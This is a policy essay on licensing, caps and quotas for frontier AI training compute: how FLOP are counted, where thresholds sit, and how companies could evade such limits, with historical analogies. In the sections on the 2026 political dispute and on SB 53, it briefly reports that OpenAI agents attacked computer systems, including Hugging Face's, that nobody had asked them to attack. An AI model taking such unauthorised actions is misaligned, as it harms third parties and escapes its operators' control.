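# Licensing quotas for frontier AI compute: evasion and enforcement

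## Proposals to license or cap large training runs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them by running very large computations on specialised chips. Several researchers, campaign groups and legislators want governments to control those computations directly. Under their proposals, a developer would need a licence before starting a computation above a certain size, or would face a fixed limit on the computing power it may use. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a rule in force. Governments have long used licences and quotas to control other things, including fish, whales, pollution, imports, refrigerants, oil and computer chips, and regulated parties evaded many of those limits. Whether a limit on AI computing power would hold depends a good deal on how its designers deal with the same kinds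 of evasion.

### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Developers usually begin with pre-training, which gives the model its general abilities, and then use post-training to improve particular skills and shape its behaviour. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Inference uses much the same chips as training, so a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new model.

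Compute means the computing power that goes into training or running models. One can count it in chips, in chip-hours or in total arithmetic operations. For a training run the usual measure is the total number of operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The calculation is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

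Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip often used for comparison, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed for thirty days (2.6 million seconds) perform about 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or roughly 10^25 FLOP.

The figure can also be estimated from the model. For conventional pre-training, total FLOP is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods should roughly agree, so a regulator who finds a large gap between them has reason to ask questions.

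*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were already somewhat behind the frontier in 2025. The training compute of top models grew about 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025).

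### Why regulators look to compute

Inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool. Training also needs data and algorithms, but these give inspectors nothing to count, because they are information that anyone with access can copy in minutes without removing the original.

Very few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A government, or more realistically a few governments together, could record every new chip as it leaves the factory.

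Frontier training also requires thousands of closely connected chips, and the buildings that house them are conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (any mix of chips with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The chips can also be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, without any power to demand records.

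The same count leaves 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which weakens the case for regulating compute. Tracking chips at the factory would miss these because they have already left it. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it "pragmatic, albeit indirect", and they accept that better algorithms will let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold will go out of date. They propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold, using broad tests of capability to decide when to lower it.

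### Reporting, licences, caps and quotas

Public debate tends to run together four instruments that give a regulator very different powers.

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell the regulator about matters such as the size of a planned run, its total compute use or a safety incident, but it does not let the regulator refuse the activity. The main risk is that developers will file false reports.

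A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before starting a large training run. The regulator can refuse it or attach conditions. If rivals cannot get a licence, the holder earns extra profit, which economists call a rent. Applicants therefore have a motive to influence the officials who grant licences.

A cap on the compute used in each training run requires no case-by-case decisions, at least in principle, but it does not limit the number of runs below the cap. A company under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could carry out twenty runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It may also be tempted to split one large project into parts that each fall below the cap, a practice known in banking regulation as structuring.

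A quota on total use gives each company or country a fixed amount of compute for a period and lets it decide how to use it. Splitting a training run into smaller ones does not get around the quota, because the parts add up to the same total. However, the regulator has to measure all compute use, including inference, or find a reliable way to tell inference from training. The closest any government has come to such a quota is the US chip quotas of 2025, which would have limited how many chips most countries could import. The US government withdrew them before they took effect.

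### What existing laws require

None of the main AI safety laws enacted so far is a licensing regime, although they look like one because they also set thresholds in FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Since August 2025, such developers have also had to test their models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The Commission does not issue permits to begin training, though it can intervene against a model afterwards.

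California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would rely on transparency and audits. None of these measures limits the size of the model that a compliant company can train.

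Some American bills go further without restricting compute itself. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would make developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block a model is close to a licence, but it applies only once the model exists. People who worry about theft of a finished model, or about what a company does with it internally, want the decision made earlier.

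### The main proposals compared

Four documents from 2025 propose limits on training itself. *A Narrow Path* is by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues. *Keep the Future Human* is by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. The third document is by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who are mostly independent researchers, with one co-author from the campaign group PauseAI. The fourth is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI smarter than humans. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and the conversions into H100-equivalents use 10^15 operations per second per chip.

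| Proposal | Permission needed from | Ban above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents); ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents); ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate level | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |
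| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Registration and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

The 10^25 figure in the third row deserves some caution. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition, but the earlier paper, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, gives it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. That paper mainly discusses tools for enforcing a ceiling, including usage quotas, limits on chip production, and chips that need a renewable licence to keep working.

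Scher and colleagues propose limits a thousand times lower than those of Miotti and Aguirre because their aim is different. Miotti and Aguirre's limits, with licences from 10^25 FLOP and a ban only above 10^27, would let development continue for a while under supervision. Scher and colleagues' ban above 10^24 would stop it, and would have made both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B illegal to train. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be monitored and would also need approval from the authorities, which is effectively a licensing requirement.

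The hardware thresholds matter because a regulator can count chips before anyone uses them, while the size of a run is certain only at its end. A cluster just under the hardware threshold should be too slow to reach the training threshold in any useful time. By the formula above, with chips running at 40% of full speed, the largest unlicensed cluster would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP under Aguirre's numbers and nearly eight years under Miotti's. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach Scher and colleagues' ban at 10^24, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, where the duty to seek approval begins. Their hardware threshold therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the approval requirement. All these times would be shorter if somebody linked several small clusters together.

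A low limit also costs more to enforce because the number of sites to watch rises steeply and small sites resemble ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit is lowered, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail.

The proposal in Congress closest to a licence is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system. The head of the agency would define "advanced" AI, could move the threshold as technology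 changes, and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Giving one office this much discretion would help keep the threshold current but also make the office an obvious target for lobbying.

The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate proposal by Senator Sanders's office, would halt construction of new AI data centres. This would restrict the future supply of compute but leave existing chips free for any use.

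### Backers, objectors and the dispute of autumn 2026

Some of the support comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, Constantin notes, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked for a mechanism to pace development. The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The poll measured opinion on the speed of development, not on whether a federal agency should issue training permits.

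On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He proposed first giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and the last step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

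The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

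In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving the company currently in the lead a say in how fast AI development proceeds. This objection applies particularly to quotas. If a regulator bases allowances on current use, as regulators often do, the law protects the leader's advantage.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on better models. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and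 that Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

This speed limit is set in days, while the proposals in the table set limits in FLOP, and the difference matters for enforcement. An inspector can verify a number of chips without access to the company's software, but to verify a waiting period, the inspector must know what staff and AI agents are doing with a particular model. This is presumably why Amodei puts evaluators inside the building.

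Critics who want stronger action were unimpressed by Amodei's offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm, but considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

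Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues dispute the last claim because they think nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe. They partly agree with him about the rivalry with China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they want an agreement that the two countries lead together and enforce worldwide. They concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

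The Sanders–Casar bill's prospects may be improving slightly. In September, Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The November elections produced an incoming Democratic majority, and Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, although moderate Democrats have not committed themselves. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Routes of evasion and a test of success

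If a licensing or quota law does pass, the regulated companies, and the countries that host them, will have four main ways round it:

- Bribery: a company pays or favours the officials who issue licences, set quotas or inspect sites.
- Exemptions: users obtain permission to exceed or ignore the limit, as a class or case by case, until the exceptions swallow much of the rule.
- Relocation: a company moves the activity, or the chips it needs, to a place where the limit does not apply.
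- Misreporting: a company gives the regulator false or incomplete figures.

The history of other quotas shows which designs withstood these pressures, but official compliance figures are not a fair test, because a whaling fleet that takes more than its quota will also report that it did not. A design held up if evidence independent of the regulated party's reports shows that the limit was kept for years. Such evidence might come from inspectors' counts, a trading partner's customs records, measurements of a gas in the atmosphere, or private logbooks that surface later. Where nobody collected such evidence, we do not know whether the design held up.

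Even with this test, the comparison has limits. The best-documented cases are the ones that attracted historians, auditors and prosecutors, often because something went badly wrong, so the failure rate among them is a poor guide to how often quotas fail in general. Undetected evasion creates the opposite bias because it is missing from the record, and a quota with weak monitoring can appear to have less evasion than one with good inspectors.

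Compute also differs from fish or refrigerants in who uses it. A fisheries agency may have to watch thousands of boats, while only a handful of companies carry out the largest training runs, and a regulator could afford permanent staff at every one of them. But each company has far more to gain from cheating than any boat owner, and far better access to politicians. Karpf points out that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A fish stock can survive a catch a few per cent over the quota, but how much evasion a compute cap can tolerate depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent even one catastrophic model, as it is for Scher and colleagues, a regime that stops 95% of illegal runs has failed. For a law meant only to slow the industry, stopping 95% would be a good result.

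## Choosing what to count and where to set the limit

The rule for counting compute can matter more than the numerical limit, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, though most of the public argument is about the limit. Two honest companies could train the same model and report totals that differ by a factor of more than twenty because they counted different parts of the work. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would look for the rule that gave the lowest total.

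### The standard estimate

In the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, the six comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the chips perform about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They need about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

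The result is nearly twice the European Union's line of 10^25 and less than a fifth of California's line of 10^26.

"Parameters" here means active parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If 20 billion of the 200 billion parameters are active for each token, the total falls to 1.8 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. The developer has not cheated, since the chips do a tenth of the work, but a regulator who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the model's compute tenfold.

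Unusual designs cause harder disputes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that the factor of six might fall to as little as 0.16 for networks whose parameters take only one-bit values. Our example would then come to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. They also say in an annex that all operations should count equally, whatever their precision. A law that adopted both passages would give developers of such networks a good case for reporting about a thirty-eighth of the standard figure.

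### What belongs in the total

A study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, contains the most detailed public counting rules for the EU threshold, although it does not represent the Commission's position. They count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

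The table applies these rules to the example. The extra amounts are invented, except the one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its share matches the roughly 20% of total compute that DeepSeek-R1's developer spent on post-training.

| Work | Compute, in 10^25 FLOP | Do Erben and colleagues count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 1.8 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | Yes, including the answers that the model generates for its own training |
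| Later fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 0.12 | Yes |
| Synthetic data: a model of the same size writes 50 trillion tokens, most of which the developer discards | 2.0 | No |
| Failed and experimental runs | 1.8 | No |
| Distillation: a teacher model with 2 trillion parameters scores all 15 trillion training tokens | 6.0 | Yes |
| The teacher's own training on 30 trillion tokens | 36 | No |

Counting only the main run gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the final model. Erben and colleagues' rules give 8.4 × 10^25 for the same model, just below California's threshold, and counting everything in the table gives 4.8 × 10^26.

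A narrow definition can miss most of the computation in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation. Language models increasingly learn in a similar way, by generating many attempts at a problem and being rewarded for the good ones.

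Sources disagree on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues leave it out because a developer can reuse the text for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count it. Those guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

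Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues count the computation the teacher performs when it scores the student's training text, but not the computation used to create the teacher. If the teacher instead writes ordinary text for the student to read, they treat that text as reusable synthetic data and don't count the computation that produced it. A developer could therefore have the teacher write text instead of scoring it, and pass on much of the same knowledge with less computation counted.

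Fine-tuning by the original developer counts toward a model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats another company that modifies a finished model as a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This limit rises with the original model's compute, so a company modifying a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could use almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's threshold for a frontier model, without becoming a provider.

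Excluding failed runs makes sense if FLOP are a rough guide to what one model can do, since an abandoned experiment adds little to the model that the company releases. A quota on total use should count them, because they occupy the same chips as successful runs, and a company that defined "failed" broadly could do a great deal of research outside its quota. A regime that combines a licence for each model with a quota for each company therefore needs two totals, one that excludes failed runs and one that includes them.

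Measurement error adds some slack. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates and average them, but their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. A developer with estimates of 0.85 and 1.19 × 10^25 would be just over the EU threshold using the geometric mean and just under it using the harmonic mean. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total. If those items are also left out of the sum, a run of almost 1.25 × 10^25 could pass as one below 10^25. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error.

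This slack matters little if reaching the limit triggers only paperwork. A licensing law should probably require a developer to apply once the upper end of the estimate reaches the limit, which would give the developer a reason to measure carefully.

### 10^25 or 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how hard it is to plan an agency's workload around a fixed threshold.

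Since then, a disclosure from Anthropic has weakened the case for the higher threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore exclude most of a leading developer's models from that year. One larger model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but the duty to publish a report on release applies to each model separately.

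The best argument for 10^25 is that capable models now take less compute to train, so frontier models can fall below a threshold that once caught them. The lower threshold also leaves room for undercounting. Some harmless models will exceed it, but in the EU their developers can argue that these models lack the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can accept the argument and lift the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold as subject to those duties. A regulator with a high threshold and no power of designation could not cover the dangerous models that its threshold missed.

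David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the proposed threshold would cover small companies and independent developers, for whom the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden than for rich laboratories.

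Sacks's figure for leading models fits poorly with McCandlish's. They could both be right if Sacks meant the very largest runs, or if the two were counting different work. No government can easily settle the question, because the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The objection about cost has some force, but "small" needs a definition. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At typical 2025 rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour, the chips alone would cost about $14 million to $21 million. No hobbyist will cross that threshold by accident, though a well-funded start-up might. If crossing it requires only a notification, the start-up loses a few days of staff time, but if it requires a licence that takes six months to obtain, the delay could put the start-up out of business.

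California dealt with this by adding a second test to SB 53, for annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A revenue test is a reasonable way to share out paperwork, but it would be a mistake in a licensing law, because a company's low revenue does not make its model any less dangerous.

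A threshold can also change before a law passes, as the revenue test did. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology may advise the legislature on a new scope but may not change it.

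Events moved faster than that timetable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

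California published a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November 2026. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these measures regulate what developers do, so they depend less than SB 53 does on setting the right FLOP threshold.

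Any fixed threshold will need revision, and the reasons for revising it conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a small agency facing more and more applications will want to raise it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. A moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it would be a poor basis for a cap, because each time the leading developer trained a bigger model, everyone else could train a bigger one without a licence.

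### The blue whale unit and the H100-equivalent

A limit on hardware raises a similar problem, because chips differ and the regulator needs a rate for converting one type into another. Whaling quotas famously used a bad conversion rate.

Whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention meant both to conserve whales and to keep the industry in business. The Commission set a single yearly quota for the Antarctic, the most important hunting ground, in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. The quota began at 16,000 units, which the fleets could in principle fill with 16,000 blue whales, 96,000 sei whales or any mixture.

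The unit measured oil, although each species was at risk separately. Crews had good reason to shoot any blue whale they met, since one yielded as much oil as two fin whales. The quota did not tighten as blue whales became scarce. The fleets turned to fin whales and later to sei whales, and for years the total looked orderly while one species after another collapsed. Branch, Matsuoka and Miyashita estimated in 2004 that Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in 1973. The Commission protected the species in the mid-1960s and replaced the unit with separate quotas for each species in 1972.

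The unit was only one cause. Whalers had killed most of the blue whales before the Commission existed, the quota was too high for the stocks as a whole, and Soviet fleets hid large catches.

The H100-equivalent converts different chips into one unit according to their arithmetic speed, as the blue whale unit converted species according to their oil. It is much safer in one respect, because chips can replace one another, whereas two fin whales could not replace a blue whale. If a company can train the same model on 10,000 H100s or on 5,000 chips that are twice as fast, the regulator has no reason to care which it uses.

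Speed is an imperfect measure for a quota because equally fast chips are not always equally useful. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the regulator counts only 16-bit speed, manufacturers can design chips that are slow at 16 bits and very fast at lower precision. Memory and networking also matter, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues report that training runs typically achieve only 20% to 60% of the theoretical speed.

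Nvidia has already designed a chip to stay under a limit set in a unit of this kind. US export rules of October 2023 restricted chips mainly by arithmetic speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20 for Chinese customers. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so it counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents. But it has roughly 20% more memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it good at running finished models and at generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. Like the whalers' separate quotas, the new requirement covered things the single unit had left out.

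A compute quota could do the same from the start. The regulator would publish a conversion table covering each chip model, rate each chip by its speed in the fastest number format suitable for training, and set a separate limit on memory bandwidth. It would also need to update the table whenever a new chip appeared.

The whaling lesson also applies to FLOP thresholds. A single threshold for all models treats a general chatbot and a specialised biology model alike, though the biology model may be dangerous at a far smaller size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

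### Crowding below the line

Companies change their behaviour to stay under legal thresholds, and the best-known evidence comes from French labour law. A French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and faced stricter rules on collective redundancies. Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

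In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the rules cost affected firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy lost more than this figure suggests because productive firms stayed small. The main estimate of the loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

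Part of the crowding may have come from under-reporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues concluded in 2022 that many firms with 50 or more employees had declared 49.

Developers can control FLOP more precisely than an employer can control headcount, because they plan the size of a run in advance and can stop it on any day. If a licence were required at 10^25 FLOP, one would expect some runs at 9 × 10^24, some of them honestly reported. McCandlish's disclosure does not show that a developer has limited a run to stay below 10^26. A company may prefer smaller models because they cost less to serve, and "under 10^26" could mean 2 × 10^25.

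The economists detected crowding using records for tens of thousands of firms. Only a few companies train models near the frontier, so a regulator would have to examine individual runs instead. Requiring notification at a third of the licensing threshold would help, because the regulator would already have a file on every run close to the threshold. Duties that increase in several steps would also help, because an evader would gain less by staying below any one step.

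### Adding related runs together

A developer can also stay below the limit by dividing one project into several training runs. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and customers soon learned to avoid the reports by bringing $9,000 at a time.

The law deals with split cash transactions in two ways. A bank must add up all the cash deposits, or all the cash withdrawals, that it knows one person has made in a business day, and file a report if the total exceeds $10,000. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is clean and each transaction is legal. This offence covers people who avoid the daily total by spreading deposits over several days or banks, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

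It was difficult to settle what intent prosecutors should have to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 from several banks to pay a casino. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, leaving prosecutors to prove only that the purpose was to avoid the report. The broader offence then caught people whose money was legal. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general found a legal source in about nine out of ten sampled seizures where it could trace the money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

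An equivalent rule for compute might read:

> A developer must add up the compute of all training runs that contribute to the same model, or to models that it operates as one system. The total includes runs by affiliated companies, contractors and partners. A run contributes if a later model uses its parameters, or uses outputs that the developer generated for that purpose. The developer needs a licence before starting any run that would take the total over the limit. Dividing a project to avoid this requirement is an offence.

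This rule adds up compute across a model's ancestry rather than over a fixed period. A one-day window works for cash transactions, but a developer could get around a fixed period by waiting for it to pass between two halves of a training run. The drawback of counting by ancestry is that a model in continuous development will eventually cross any threshold, however small each update. That may be acceptable for a licence, since the model becomes more capable along the way.

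The clause about models that operate as one system goes further than Erben and colleagues, who would count a mixture of experts built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP as 10^25, the size of the largest, rather than 10^26. They argue that such a combination reuses existing abilities and does not become ten times as capable. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence of it and would change the rule if it happened. This is sensible for a reporting duty, but a licensing law would create a much stronger incentive to hide compute. A better rule for licensing would add up all the parts whenever one developer trained them for the same product.

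The cases involving legal money show the danger of defining the offence too broadly. Laboratories run many small experiments for ordinary scientific reasons, and a prosecutor could make almost any research programme look like one project split up to stay under the limit. Developers could protect themselves by filing a plan in advance that lists the related runs and their expected size.

Cloud companies, like banks, can add up only the transactions they know about. Ansari notes that a customer can spread its work across several providers, each of which sees only its own share. He describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. This tracking would work much better if every provider sent its figures to one regulator. Dividing a single run among several small sites is a different problem,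 because the total stays the same and the difficulty is finding the sites.

### FLOP, chips, money or capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best one available for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The alternatives also have weaknesses.

| Limit on | What it misses | Who can check it |
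|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Better algorithms, extra computation when the model answers, and any work the counting rule excludes | The developer; cloud companies for rented chips; outsiders only by estimate |
| Chips owned | Rented chips, and what the owner uses its chips for | Inspectors, with sales and customs records |
| Spending | Cheaper chips and methods, and chips the company has already paid for | Auditors, from invoices and accounts |
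| Tested capability | Abilities the testers fail to bring out, and everything before there is a model to test | Evaluators with close access to the model |

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied a spending test to some fine-tuned models, covering them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the developer would have had to calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud compute, so a company could not have avoided the limit by renting chips from its own subsidiary at a discount. But Epoch AI, which Erben and colleagues cite, estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a fixed spending limit would allow almost four times as much compute after five years, and better algorithms would also make each operation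 more productive.

Most regulators care mainly about capability, but they have to license training before there is a model to test. They can still test the developer's previous model and make the results a condition of the next licence. Tests can also catch a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold, as the EU's power of designation is meant to do.

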